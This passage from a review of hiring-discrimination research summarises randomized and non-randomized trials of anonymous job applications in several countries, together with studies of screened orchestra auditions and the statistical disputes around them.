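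Behaghel and colleagues concluded that the results did not justify extending anonymous résumés to all employers. They suggested that companies warn recruiters that they tend to prefer people like themselves, and vary who reads the applications. According to *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions*, France nevertheless made anonymous résumés compulsory for large companies in 2014, then dropped the rule in 2015 because of practical and legal difficulties.

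### When the preference runs the other way

*Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that the Australian government's behavioral economics team ran with more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies. Each official read the CVs of 16 invented candidates for a senior post and shortlisted five. The team randomly assigned the officials to three groups. The first saw names on the CVs, such as Gary Richards, the second saw the same CVs with the sexes swapped, so that Gary became Wendy, and the third saw CVs identified only by number. Three CVs had Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern names, and one had a ticked box identifying the candidate as Indigenous.

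In this design, the same CV had to pass as a man's or a woman's, so it could not contain the cues to sex found in real applicants' CVs. Leakage from such cues is a problem in most trials of masking, but it is unlikely to explain the results here.

The officials favored women and minorities. Compared with the numbered version, a CV was 2.9% more likely to make the shortlist under a woman's name and 3.2% less likely under a man's. Each official picked five of 16 candidates, so the average chance was 31% and these differences amount to about one percentage point each, though they are statistically significant. When the officials could identify them, minority men were 5.8% more likely to make the shortlist and minority women were 8.6% more likely.

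The largest effect for any candidate was 22.2%, for the Indigenous woman, and hers was the only minority result that was significant on its own. However, it depends on one CV, and a slight preference helps a candidate near the cut-off more than one far above or below it.

| Officials reading the CVs | Minority men, when identified | Minority women, when identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.6% more likely | 13.6% more likely |
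| Women | 1.8% more likely | 5.5% more likely |

Officials aged 40 or over favored minority women more than their younger colleagues did, and staff in human resources favored them most, by 41.4%. Some agencies showed no real preference, while in one, minority men were 55.4% more likely to be shortlisted when they were identified. These groups were small, so their figures are less reliable than the overall result.

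Whether masking "worked" here depends on an agency's goal. Officials favored the same CV when it carried a woman's name rather than a man's, and replacing names with numbers removed that preference. This is a success by the standard of fairness through unawareness, and US law treats a preference for either sex as disparate treatment. But women made up 59% of Australian Public Service staff and held only 42.9% of the most senior posts, and the service had adopted a strategy in 2016 to correct that shortage. Hiscox and colleagues concluded that masking would hinder this effort, though they allowed that it might still suit particular selection processes because the agencies varied so much.

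*Anonymous Job Applications of Fresh Ph.D. Economists* (Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports a similar result from a smaller trial with real applicants. The applicants had new doctorates and were applying to a European economic research institution. For a randomly chosen group, evaluators did not see name, gender, age, contact details or nationality. Masking made no difference to an applicant's overall chance of an interview. Women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, but not with anonymous ones.

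Krause-Pilatus and colleagues also found that evaluators weighed certain professional signals differently when they could not see who the applicant was. This agrees with the French evidence that the first few lines of a résumé affect how recruiters interpret the rest. But all the applications went to one institution, so the women's lost advantage may reflect the preferences of a few evaluators.

### A gap that moved because the majority lost

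The Canadian federal government tested masking in real hiring in 2017. The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Anonymized Recruitment Pilot Project* describes 27 hiring processes, each with two reviewers who judged every application separately. The pilot randomized which version of each application a reviewer saw, but not the choice of reviewers. Both reviewers read a quarter of the applications in full and another quarter masked. For the remaining half, one reviewer saw the full version and the other saw the masked one.

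Each reviewer therefore judged about as many masked applications as full ones, so a strict reviewer could not bias the result. The 54 reviewers made 4,452 decisions about 2,226 candidates. Of the candidates, 685 described themselves as members of a visible minority, the official Canadian term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous.

Trained staff removed candidates' names, citizenship, addresses, languages, religion, places and publications, along with the names of schools and former employers. They left gender visible because it is easy to tell from an application written in French. The table shows the share of candidates whom reviewers passed to the next stage.

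| | Full application | Masked application | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible minorities | 47.3% | 46.0% | −1.3 points |
| All other candidates | 48.7% | 42.0% | −6.7 points |

The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Release of report on Name-Blind Recruitment Pilot Project* (2018) found that masking had no effect on decisions about visible minorities but significantly reduced the number of other candidates who got through. As a result, the success rate of visible minorities went from 1.4 percentage points below that of other candidates to 4 points above it.

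Removing the names of schools and employers may have lowered everyone's chances by hiding evidence of merit, while removing signs of origin may have made up most of that loss for visible minorities by ending a disadvantage they had faced. Alternatively, reviewers may have given less credit to the schools and employers on minority candidates' applications, perhaps because more of those schools and employers were foreign, so that hiding the names lowered these candidates' chances less.

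The 5.4-point difference between the two groups' losses could be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about six points if every decision counted as independent. Visible minorities could also have gained or lost a few points without the pilot detecting it.

The design may also have exaggerated the losses. Reviewers read masked and full applications for the same post, and the masked ones, with schools and employers blacked out, must have looked sparse by comparison. If every application had been masked, reviewers might have adjusted their standards.

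The Public Service Commission of Canada found the redaction labor-intensive and warned that it could remove information about skills. The Commission limited its analysis to visible minorities because only 73 candidates declared themselves Aboriginal and only 102 declared a disability. The pilot ended at the first screening, so it did not measure who was hired.

### Volunteers and hypothetical choices

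The French and Canadian trials both relied on employers who volunteered. If the employers most likely to discriminate decline to take part, a trial tests masking where there is the least discrimination to correct. It may also find that masking harms minority applicants if the volunteers had been helping them. In France, selection began before companies replied, because advisers offered the trial to fewer than half of the eligible companies in early 2010.

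Suppose France had required all the invited companies to use anonymous résumés, and the gap had widened by 10.7 points at the 62% that volunteered. For the average gap to stay the same, masking would have had to narrow it by about 17 points at the 38% that refused. That is more than three times the callback gap that Braun and colleagues found between Black and white men in US management jobs. At the lower end of the margin of error, though, the volunteers' gap widened by about four points, and the refusers' gap would need to narrow by only six. In that case, self-selection could be enough to make a policy that did no harm overall look harmful.

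The city of Helsinki planned a randomized trial in 2020 but dropped the random assignment, partly because there were fewer vacancies than expected, and instead made masking compulsory for 13 job titles. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that managers' characteristics did not predict who used masking while it was compulsory. After the city made masking optional in 2021, the managers who chose it were more often men, younger and Finnish-speaking.

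Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of how much these managers discriminated, so they could not say in which direction the selection would bias the results. The city hired more applicants with foreign-sounding names under the compulsory scheme. This is consistent with a mandate reaching employers that a voluntary trial misses, but the comparison was not randomized, and Helsinki differs from French companies in many other ways.

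Hypothetical choices have a different weakness. The Australian officials risked nothing by shortlisting an invented candidate, because they would never have to work with that person. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful to appear fair. The results did not change when Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few participants who might have guessed the study's purpose. A survey a few weeks later found that the participants' views on diversity were typical of officials at their level.

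These checks make it less likely that the sample was unusual, but they cannot show that officials would choose the same way when filling a real post. An earlier Australian study sent fake applications to real employers with entry-level jobs and found discrimination against ethnic minorities. That study involved different jobs and employers, and it also differed in that the employers did not know they were being tested.

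The Canadian officials designed their pilot to avoid fabricated résumés and fictitious vacancies, as one of them explained at a parliamentary hearing (openparliament.ca). But the reviewers knew about the pilot, which probably affected the results in the same direction as volunteering. People who know that researchers are watching have a reason to discriminate less when they can see names, which leaves less discrimination for masking to remove. The French, Australian and Canadian trials are therefore better evidence about employers who already try to be fair than about those who do not.

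A trial that masks applications after they arrive also misses people who would have applied only if they had known about the masking. In France, notices in job centers and on the Pôle Emploi website told candidates that their résumés might be made anonymous. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether masking changes who applies, using a simulated market for a coding task. Candidates' résumés either showed or hid their gender and age. When these details were hidden, more of the people who did not fit the stereotype for the task applied. An employer could gain applicants this way even if masking left each applicant's chances unchanged.

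The table sets out the trials that measured employers' decisions. A dash means that the main results do not cover that stage.

| Country and source | Design | Sample | What was hidden | Effect of masking on callbacks or shortlisting | Effect of masking on offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Behaghel and colleagues | Real vacancies at volunteer companies, randomized by vacancy | 1,268 candidates, 598 vacancies | Name, address, sex, nationality, photo, age, family details | Minority gap widened by 10.7 points; no average change for women | Minority hiring gap widened by 3.7 points |
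| Australia, Hiscox and colleagues | Hypothetical shortlisting, randomized by official | Over 2,100 officials, 16 CVs | Names and the Indigenous tick box | Women's chances fell by 2.9%, men's rose by 3.2% | – |
| Canada, Public Service Commission of Canada | Real vacancies at volunteer organizations, randomized by application | 2,226 candidates, 54 reviewers | Names, origin, schools, employers, languages, places, religion, publications | No clear change for visible minorities; others fell by 6.7 points | – |
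| One European research institution, Krause-Pilatus and colleagues | Real applications, randomized | New PhD economists | Name, gender, age, contact details, nationality | No overall change; women's advantage disappeared | – |
| UK, *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* | Simulated market, randomized | 4,674 online participants | First names, used to signal gender | – | Women 8% less likely to be hired |

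## Anonymous application pilots without randomization

Most employers that have tried masking did not randomize which applications were masked. They masked applications in some departments, or for some months, and compared the results with whatever data they could find on ordinary hiring. These pilots are weaker evidence than a randomized trial of whether masking caused a change, but they show how masking works in day-to-day hiring. Evaluators of the Swedish and German pilots recorded its costs and how applicants' identities were revealed despite it.

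### Gothenburg's masked districts

In February 2004 Gothenburg's city council voted to try masking job applications, mainly to help immigrants get municipal jobs. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) studied two of the city's 21 districts, Centrum and Kortedala, which used masked forms in a pilot that ran until June 2006. It compared them with a third district, Gunnared, which kept its usual procedure.

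Applicants in the masked districts filled in a form about their education, work experience and current job, and were told not to reveal their sex, their origin, or the name of their school or university. Managers chose interviewees from these forms alone and then received the full applications.

The data cover 3,529 applicants for 109 vacancies, 62 of them masked. Åslund and Nordström Skans compared applicants for the same vacancy and adjusted for how well their education and experience matched the advertisement. They then took the remaining gap between groups in masked vacancies and subtracted the gap in ordinary ones. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means the first group did worse.

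| | Ordinary vacancies | Masked vacancies | Estimated effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview: women compared with men | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Interview: non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Job offer: women compared with men | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Job offer: non-Western compared with Swedish origin | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

People of non-Western origin had close to half the usual chance of an interview with ordinary applications. With masked forms, neither gap in interviews was distinguishable from zero. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Skans, 2012), the published version of the study, reported that masking raised both groups' chances of an interview.

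### The gap that came back at the interview

Non-Western applicants got more interviews but no more job offers. Managers seem to have discriminated against them after the interview instead of before it.

The data are consistent with this reading but don't establish it. Only 167 applicants received an offer, and within the margin of error, masking could have raised or lowered non-Western applicants' chance of an offer by nearly four percentage points. The average applicant's chance was 5%. Masked vacancies also drew about half as many applicants, so 7% of applicants got an offer, compared with 3% in ordinary vacancies. A gap of about two points is a smaller relative disadvantage at 7% than at 3%, but a statistical model better suited to small probabilities also found no clear improvement.

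An interview reveals both an applicant's origin and how well they speak Swedish. The masked form left out the cover letter, which would normally give the manager a hint of the applicant's language skills. In *Language Proficiency and Hiring of Immigrants*, a field experiment with thousands of fictitious résumés, raising the language of the cover letter from the lowest level to near-native almost doubled callbacks. Åslund and Nordström Skans adjusted for poor written language but had no measure of speech, so some rejections after the interview may have been due to language.

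The effect of masking also depended on where applicants had studied. Masking raised the interview chances of non-Western applicants with a Swedish education by about 13 percentage points. For those educated abroad, the estimated increase was four points, which could be due to chance. There is weak evidence that their chances of a job offer fell, perhaps because managers discovered only at the interview stage that their degrees came from foreign universities.

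Women kept their gains after managers learned their sex. In ordinary vacancies, women who reached an interview were about 16 percentage points less likely than men to get the job, while in masked vacancies they were about eight points more likely. Masking probably doesn't explain all of this difference. If biased managers had been letting only the strongest women through, masked screening should have added somewhat weaker candidates, and women's success rate at interview should have fallen. Managers in the masked districts may have been more favorable to women.

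### What a comparison between districts can establish

Åslund and Nordström Skans's method assumes that, without masking, managers in Centrum and Kortedala would have treated each group as managers in Gunnared did. They had no earlier data from the masked districts to test this assumption. The districts' populations also differed, with 48% of residents born abroad in Gunnared, 28% in Kortedala and about 15% in Centrum.

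Several facts make the assumption more believable. All three districts hire from the same local labor market for the same kinds of work. Their personnel offices decided whether to take part, and the managers who chose the staff had no direct say. The penalty for non-Western applicants in Gunnared was also about as large as the penalty found in Swedish name-swap experiments elsewhere.

A bigger worry is that the districts advertised different mixes of jobs. The masked districts advertised 11 management posts and Gunnared only one, so the main analysis gives more weight to unmasked vacancies that resemble the masked ones. Without this weighting, the effect on women's interviews is still eight points, but the effect for non-Western applicants halves to four and could be due to chance. The pilot is therefore better evidence that masking helped women than that it helped immigrants, the group for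 whom the city had introduced it.

The result for immigrants differs from that of the French trial, in which masking reduced interviews for minority candidates. Two things might explain this. Non-Western applicants in Gunnared had faced a much larger disadvantage than minority candidates with named résumés in France, so masking had more discrimination to remove. Masking in Gothenburg also included managers who had not volunteered for it. Neither explanation is proven, because the two countries also masked different details for different jobs.

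### What the forms still gave away

*Avidentifierade jobbansökningar* (Sibbmark, 2007) followed the same pilot from inside the personnel offices, including a culture department that masked applications for nine vacancies. Staff there began by summarizing each application themselves, but this took so long that they switched to forms after three vacancies. In Centrum, one person worked half-time checking forms and filling them in for applicants who had sent an ordinary application. In Kortedala, staff had to mask 30% of applications themselves.

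Even so, 35% of the forms from Centrum and Kortedala contained something that could reveal the applicant's identity. A quarter named an employer or the place of an earlier job, and 12% named a place of education. Kortedala initially let managers read an anonymous personal letter, but moved it to the second stage because so many letters revealed who had written them.

Managers also had other ways to identify applicants. More than 70% of those surveyed had heard directly from an applicant during their latest masked recruitment. About half had known in advance that a particular person would apply. Of the 22 who said whether they could find that person among the masked forms, 20 said they always or sometimes could. Sibbmark suggests that the advertisement name someone other than the hiring manager as the contact.

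These leaks probably made masking look less effective than it could be. When Åslund and Nordström Skans excluded applications that contained identifying details, the estimated gain in interviews rose to 12 points for women and 10.5 for non-Western applicants.

Nearly 60% of the managers who had used the procedure were negative about it, and about four in five said it took longer than ordinary hiring. Half had picked applicants from the forms whom they later found unsuitable, often because a job title had not made clear what the person had done. Only 39 managers in the masked departments answered the survey, so these percentages are rough.

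### Four ways to mask an application in Germany

Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency ran a larger pilot from 2010 to early 2012. Eight organizations took part voluntarily for 12 months each: Deutsche Post DHL, Deutsche Telekom, L'Oréal, Procter & Gamble, the gift-experience company Mydays, the federal family ministry, a regional office of the employment agency and the town of Celle. They read 8,550 masked applications, invited 1,293 people to an interview or test and made 246 offers. In *Pilotprojekt „Anonymisierte Bewerbungsverfahren“* (2012), Krause, Rinne and colleagues evaluated the results and the four masking methods.

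| Method | Organizations | Staff time per application | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form that applicants fill in | 3 | Little, once someone has designed the form | No references or certificates at the first stage |
| Hiding fields in an existing online system | 1 | Very little | No attachments, so recruiters had little to go on |
| Copying details into a table | 1 | 10–15 minutes | Lost anything without a column, such as languages |
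| Blacking out text | 4 | 15–40 minutes, or 5–10 for short applications | Too slow for large numbers |

At these speeds, blacking out 100 full applications for one vacancy would take 25 to 67 hours. Every organization that used the standard form could imagine continuing to use it, while none of the others wanted to keep its own method.

Only the table hid identity almost completely, because it left out nearly everything except grades. With the other methods, recruiters could occasionally infer an applicant's group. Knowledge of Hindi, Thai or Swahili hinted at origin, and some applicants wrote *Bürokauffrau*, the feminine form of "office clerk", on a form meant to hide their sex.

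Anyone who designs a masking system has to choose, as with the table and the blacked-out file, whether to hide indirect clues to identity. Some recruiters objected to hiding them because they can explain a weak point. For example, a degree may have taken longer because the student had come from abroad or had been pregnant. Sibbmark gives an example in which masking hides a strength. An economist who trained in Cairo and worked at a bank in New York looks the same on a masked form as one who studied and worked at a bank in a small Swedish town, even when the job involves foreign clients.

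Applicants were divided as well. Of the 420 who answered a survey about the standard form, 48% preferred masked applications and 31% preferred ordinary ones. Among those with an immigrant background, 62% preferred masking. But 46% of all respondents felt they could present themselves better in an ordinary application, while 21% felt this about the masked form. Only about 9% of the people who had used the form answered the survey.

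### Why German employers got different results

Krause and colleagues analyzed nine hiring procedures. In most of them, women and people whose names suggested an immigrant background were as likely as others to pass the first stage when applications were masked. This is weak evidence on its own that masking reduced discrimination, because the groups might have had equal chances before. For seven of the procedures, the evaluators could also compare masked applications with ordinary ones, and they sorted the results into three kinds.

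1. Masking removed a disadvantage. In two organizations women's chances of an invitation rose, and in one of these they also received more offers.
2. Masking changed nothing because the employer had already been treating the groups alike. In one such case, different recruiters re-read 248 real applications in masked form and would have invited women and immigrants at about the same rates as before.
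3. Masking removed an advantage. One employer invited fewer people with an immigrant background than before, and another stopped favoring women.

This is a sensible explanation of why masking has no single effect, and it agrees with the Australian trial, in which officials favored women until names were removed. But nobody had separately measured how much these employers discriminated, so Krause and colleagues inferred each employer's earlier practice largely from the same comparison they used to measure the effect.

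The comparison groups were also poor, as the evaluators stressed. The employer that seemed to stop favoring immigrants had ten posts to fill in the earlier year and only five in the year with masked applications, and it had also changed its selection criteria. Such changes can alter the gap in invitation rates even if the employer treats each group as before. For example, an employer that invites 40% of one group and 20% of another might invite 20% and 10% when it has half as many posts. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but the second group's chance of an invitation is still half the first group's.

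These numbers are fragile, as the largest effect shows. At one employer, the chance of an invitation for people with an immigrant background was 30 percentage points higher than among the previous year's applicants. But they made up only about 3% of 809 masked applicants, or roughly 24 people, and the gain disappeared when the evaluators compared them with unmasked applications from the same year instead.

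Krause and colleagues suggest that women gained most in jobs for experienced staff because recruiters for those jobs had been expecting women to have children. They cite average work experience of six and eight years in the two organizations where women gained. But the masked applicants in the comparisons that showed those gains averaged only three or four years, which makes the explanation less convincing.

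Before-and-after comparisons like these can show that something changed when masking began, and can warn an employer that a group is losing interviews. To attribute the change to masking, the employer needs similar applicants, posts and criteria in both periods. Few of the German comparisons came close to this. The re-reading of the same 248 applications held the applicants constant, but those recruiters knew their decisions would have no consequences.

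### Masking and deliberate recruitment

Personnel staff in Gunnared were skeptical of masking because they thought it would hinder their efforts to hire a more ethnically diverse workforce. This is the most common objection from employers who already want to hire more people from an under-represented group, because recruiters cannot help members of that group without knowing who they are.

Krause and colleagues reply that an employer can still favor under-represented groups among equally qualified candidates after the first selection, when identity is known. This helps only candidates who pass the first selection, and masking can reduce how many people from these groups do.

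A better answer is to reveal only the characteristic that the policy concerns. The German pilot allowed exceptions for sex and disability where the law may require employers to support women or disabled people. Sibbmark proposes that when a manager has a reason to look for one sex, personnel staff, who see the whole application, mark the forms or sort them by category. The manager would then know an applicant's sex but not their name, age or origin. Masking also does not prevent employers from advertising more widely to reach under-represented groups.

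Swedish law at the time let employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates were equally qualified, but it did not allow the same preference by ethnicity. Gunnared's managers could not lawfully have favored immigrants when screening applications, so masking did not take that option away from them.

In Gunnared, the personnel office was working for diversity, yet non-Western applicants were nine percentage points less likely to get an interview than similarly qualified Swedes. An employer that rejects masking because it believes its recruiters already favor a group should first check whether they do.

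### What became of the pilots

Masking remained voluntary in Sweden and Germany. A Swedish government inquiry led to a trial at seven state workplaces in 2007, and several municipalities had experimented with masking on their own. In Germany, Krause and colleagues recommended masked applications or, failing that, "qualification-centered" ones, which omit the photograph and personal details from the first page but can still contain indirect clues to identity. The German states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg then ran pilots, according to the former's integration ministry (Integrationsministerium Rheinland-Pfalz). *Abschlussbericht des Projektes „Anonym Bewerben in Baden-Württemberg“* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2014) evaluates the Baden-Württemberg pilot.

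Employers in the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland also tried masking applicants' identities. Krause and colleagues report that Belgium adopted the practice throughout its public sector and was still using it in 2012. They also report that young foreigners in a Zurich pilot had a much better chance of getting an apprenticeship when they applied anonymously.

Researchers and advocates describe this record differently. Rinne's overview, *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, warns that masking can reduce discrimination only where there is a lot of it, and may just postpone it to a later stage of hiring. The German metalworkers' union IG Metall (2021) says that the result was almost always more interview invitations for women, immigrants and older people. The German pilot cannot support the claim about older people, because applicants' ages varied too little within each hiring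 procedure for the evaluators to measure any effect.

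## Blind auditions and blinded paper review

A job application describes work that someone did elsewhere, so an employer who masks it has to decide which facts about a person's life to remove. Orchestras and academic reviewers can instead judge a piece of the work itself, by listening to a musician play behind a screen or reading a paper with no names on it. The most famous evidence that masking reduces discrimination comes from orchestras, but it is weaker than its fame suggests.

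### What an audition screen hides

Until about 1970, the music directors of major US orchestras largely picked their own players, often from among the students of a few teachers. Orchestras then began advertising vacancies widely and letting their members sit on audition juries. Most also put up screens in the 1970s and 1980s so that juries could not recognize a favorite. *Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) describes how a screened audition works.

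1. Musicians send a résumé and often a recording. Members of the orchestra can see who they are and may turn some away.
2. The personnel manager gives each remaining candidate a number and keeps the list of names.
3. In the preliminary round, each candidate plays set excerpts for five to ten minutes behind a heavy cloth or a room divider. Some orchestras lay a carpet to muffle footsteps. Elsewhere a woman may take off her shoes while the manager supplies the footsteps.
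4. The jury rates each number and decides who goes on. Some orchestras then hold a semifinal, with or without a screen.
5. The music director joins the jury for the final, which rarely has a screen.

The screen covers only part of this process, even at the Metropolitan Opera Orchestra, which has used one in every round since 1983. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that 208 people sent résumés for a 2014 audition there, 67 played in the preliminary round, 15 in the semifinal and two in the final. About two-thirds of the applicants had dropped out or lost their chance before anyone played behind a screen.

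In a screened round, jurors learn very little about who is playing. Everyone plays the same short excerpts, which leaves little room for a personal style. Musicians and personnel managers told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who try to guess a player's identity are usually wrong. This is testimony, partly from the people who run the auditions, and nobody tested it by having jurors record their guesses.

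Hiding the player also deprives the jury of little useful information, because the excerpts are a sample of the job and can be interpreted in much the same way whoever plays them. A career history is harder to anonymize because it records where someone has lived and studied and how earlier employers treated them, all of which can hint at identity. A reader may also need to know who the applicant is to interpret a weak point in that history, as the French trial suggested.

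### The same musicians with and without a screen

Goldin and Rouse obtained confidential audition records from eight major US orchestras, covering the late 1950s to 1995. They analyzed 7,065 musicians in 588 audition rounds, or 14,121 "person-rounds" when each musician is counted once per round played. Juries used a screen in 84% of preliminary rounds and 78% of semifinals, but in only 17% of finals.

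Goldin and Rouse compared how the same woman did with and without a screen, and checked whether her chances changed more than those of men who had also played both ways. A simple comparison of screened and unscreened rounds could mislead, because different people may have entered them. If screens encouraged less experienced women to audition, women's success rate would fall even if juries had become fairer. Only 6% of the musicians had played the same type of round both ways, so the estimates rest on a small part of the data.

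The table shows how often these musicians succeeded. The last column shows how much the screen is estimated to have changed women's chances relative to men's, in percentage points, after adjusting for the year and other features of the audition. The 95% margins are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Round | Women: no screen / screen | Men: no screen / screen | Effect on women relative to men |
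|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal afterwards | 19.3% / 28.6% | 22.5% / 20.2% | +11.1 (±13) |
| Preliminary, semifinal afterwards | 13.3% / 20.0% | 0% / 8.3% | −2.5 (±49) |
| Semifinal | 56.8% / 38.5% | 29.5% / 36.8% | −23.5 (±26) |
| Final | 8.7% / 23.5% | 13.3% / 0% | +33.1 (±35) |
| Whole audition, ending in a job | 1.7% / 2.7% | 2.7% / 2.6% | +0.6 (±2.5) |

An audition as a whole counts as "screen" if the orchestra used a screen in every round, and as "no screen" if at least one round had none.

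Every margin in the last column is at least as large as the effect beside it. Goldin and Rouse call the gains in finals and in preliminaries without a semifinal statistically significant, but as estimates of women's advantage over men, these gains are significant only at the looser 90% level.

In the semifinals, by contrast, screens lowered women's chances of advancing. This held across periods, instruments and orchestras. Goldin and Rouse suggest that juries were reluctant to pass women they had doubts about in the preliminary round. After hearing the remaining women again, the juries may have wanted more of them in the final and favored them when they could see them. This is plausible, since Australian officials also favored women when CVs showed names. But Goldin and Rouse had no independent measure of what the juries wanted, so the explanation remains a guess.

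Goldin and Rouse's best control for differences between orchestras was to compare results for musicians who auditioned for the same orchestra both before and after it introduced a screen. Three orchestras introduced screens during the period, which gave 1,776 person-rounds. Women gained 4.1 points relative to men, with a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. This estimate favors the screen but is too imprecise to rule out a small loss for women.

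### How much of women's rise the screen explains

Until about 1980, none of the five highest-ranked US orchestras had more than 12% women. The New York Philharmonic had reached 35% by the 1990s. Across the major orchestras, women made up about 10% of new hires before 1970 and about 35% in the 1990s.

To estimate how much of this was due to screens, Goldin and Rouse used a second dataset, the player lists printed in concert programs, which covered 1,128 musicians who joined 11 orchestras between 1970 and 1996. They compared each orchestra's hires before and after it adopted a screen, allowing for the orchestra's own trend. The screen raised the chance that a new player was a woman by 7.5 percentage points, or 30% of the 25-point rise. The share of women among all orchestra members changes more slowly because players stay for decades, and they estimate that screens explain perhaps 25% of its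 increase.

The 7.5-point estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the screen could account for anywhere from none to three-quarters of the rise in women's share of new hires.

A different calculation, based on the audition records, gives a similar result. Suppose 30 people audition for each post. In the early period, 20% of them are women and women get 10% of the posts, so each woman has a 1.7% chance of being hired. Later, 30% are women and women get 35% of the posts, so each woman's chance is 3.9%, an increase of 2.2 percentage points. Goldin and Rouse's simplest estimate of the screen's effect on a woman's chance of being hired was about one point, roughly half of that increase.

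Goldin and Rouse calculate that women's better odds account for two-thirds of the rise in their share of new hires, and the larger number of female candidates accounts for the rest. If the screen produced half of the improvement in odds, it explains about a third of that rise. The agreement between the two methods offers limited reassurance, because the one-point estimate could also be zero. The 1997 draft of *Orchestrating Impartiality* gave a wider range, attributing between 30% and 55% of the rise among new hires to the screen.

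### The dispute over the study

The study became famous for its conclusion that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from "certain preliminary rounds" by 50%. Princeton University's press release, *Blind orchestra auditions better for women, study finds*, applied the figure to preliminary rounds in general, and politicians and TED speakers repeated it. In 2019 the Danish data scientist Jonatan Pallesen published a detailed critique of the study. The statistician Andrew Gelman took it up, and Christina Hoff Sommers then made similar objections in the *Wall Street Journal*, as Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019) recounts.

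Pallesen, in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, pointed out that the raw success rates favor men. In preliminary rounds without a semifinal, women's success rate was 4.8 percentage points below men's with a screen and 1.2 points above it without one. Semifinals and finals showed the same pattern. Goldin and Rouse had already reported this. They thought screens had drawn weaker women into the auditions, but they admitted in a footnote that they could not show this.

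The study's admirers usually understate this objection. At the three orchestras that introduced screens, women did 6.9 points worse relative to men behind a screen when Goldin and Rouse did not compare the same musicians' results with and without one. That estimate has a margin of about four points, which makes it firmer than most of the results in women's favor. The conclusion that screens helped women therefore depends on comparing the same musicians under both conditions.

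That comparison is right in principle because it removes any lasting difference in ability between the women who entered screened and unscreened rounds. It would still mislead if women improved faster than men between auditions. Goldin and Rouse adjusted for the number of earlier auditions and the time since the last one, and the estimates barely changed.

The critics are also right about the small samples. Goldin and Rouse's conclusion that a screen makes a woman several times more likely to win a final rests on very few performances. Women who had auditioned both with and without a screen won four of 17 screened finals and two of 23 open ones. If one screened win had been a loss and one open loss had been a win, the success rates would have been 18% and 13% instead of 24% and 9%.

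Gelman could not work out where the 50% came from. Goldin told the columnist Faye Flam that it came from people who had taken both blind and open auditions, and that it applied only to certain stages (*Blind auditions help women succeed*, The Japan Times, 2019). The source is almost certainly the rise from 19.3% to 28.6% in preliminaries without a semifinal, a 48% increase. All the open preliminaries in that comparison took place at one orchestra, so the figure may reflect that orchestra's juries more than juries in general.

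Pallesen also objected that a study with many tests will produce some significant results by chance. He multiplied the lowest relevant p-value, 0.042, by the eight tests in the table to get 0.33, far above the usual limit of 0.05. This correction is too harsh, because the eight tests were four rounds analyzed in two overlapping ways, but multiplying by four still gives 0.17. Gelman concluded that "the data are too noisy to form any strong conclusions" (quoted in Hot Air, 2019).

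Sommers called the finding "increasingly spurious", according to The Music Salon (2019). She also cited the Australian trial in which masking reduced women's chances (Independent Women, *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring*, 2019). That trial is weak evidence about orchestras in the 1970s, when prominent conductors claimed that women played worse than men or did not belong in an orchestra.

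In The Japan Times, Flam replied that noisy data do not prove that screens had no effect. This is correct, but the audition records are compatible with both a moderate benefit to women and no benefit, so the study cannot prove an effect either. The stronger reason to think that screens helped is that many conductors openly preferred men, and a jury cannot act on that preference if it cannot tell who is playing.

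### Stereotypes about instruments in France

*Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024), a newer study, has a better way of detecting bias. It uses records of 322 hiring competitions that 13 French orchestras held between 2001 and 2021. The records contain 12,521 performances by 5,298 musicians, of whom the orchestras hired 283. Women made up 47.5% of the candidates and 43% of the hires.

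Parodi and colleagues suspected that juries favor whichever sex usually plays an instrument. In French orchestras, most trombone and tuba players are men, and most harp and flute players are women. The researchers therefore compared women with men, screened rounds with open ones, and instruments with few women against those with many.

They left out first rounds, in which juries quickly reject many weak players. They also left out any round that followed an open one, because the jury's bias could already have affected who was in it. They then picked one performance at random for each musician, which left 1,339 performances.

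The table shows the women's odds of passing a round divided by the men's, as implied by the study's estimates. A value of 1 means the odds were equal.

| Women's share of players of the instrument | With a screen | Without a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Suppose a man has a 40% chance of passing an audition for an instrument whose players are 10% women. A woman competing against him would have about a 50% chance behind a screen and a 26% chance in full view. For an instrument whose players are 75% women, the screen helps men. An orchestra that looked only at women's overall success could therefore conclude that the screen made no difference, even though it was correcting a bias on both kinds of instrument. Goldin and Rouse mostly averaged over instruments, so they could have missed such effects.

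The musicians who did best behind a screen were those whose sex was rare on their instrument. Parodi and colleagues attribute this to a "survivor effect" during training. A girl who takes up the trombone faces discouragement that a boy does not, so girls with middling ability give up more often than equally able boys. The women who reach an audition are therefore better on average than the men. A jury that passes men and women at equal rates without a screen may still be discriminating against the women.

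This explanation assumes that a jury picks the better players when a screen hides them, which the study could not check. The evidence for the survivor effect is also fairly weak. Depending on the model, the estimate is either significant only at the 90% confidence level or just short of it. There is much stronger evidence, significant at the 99% level, that removing the screen shifts the jury's choices toward the majority sex.

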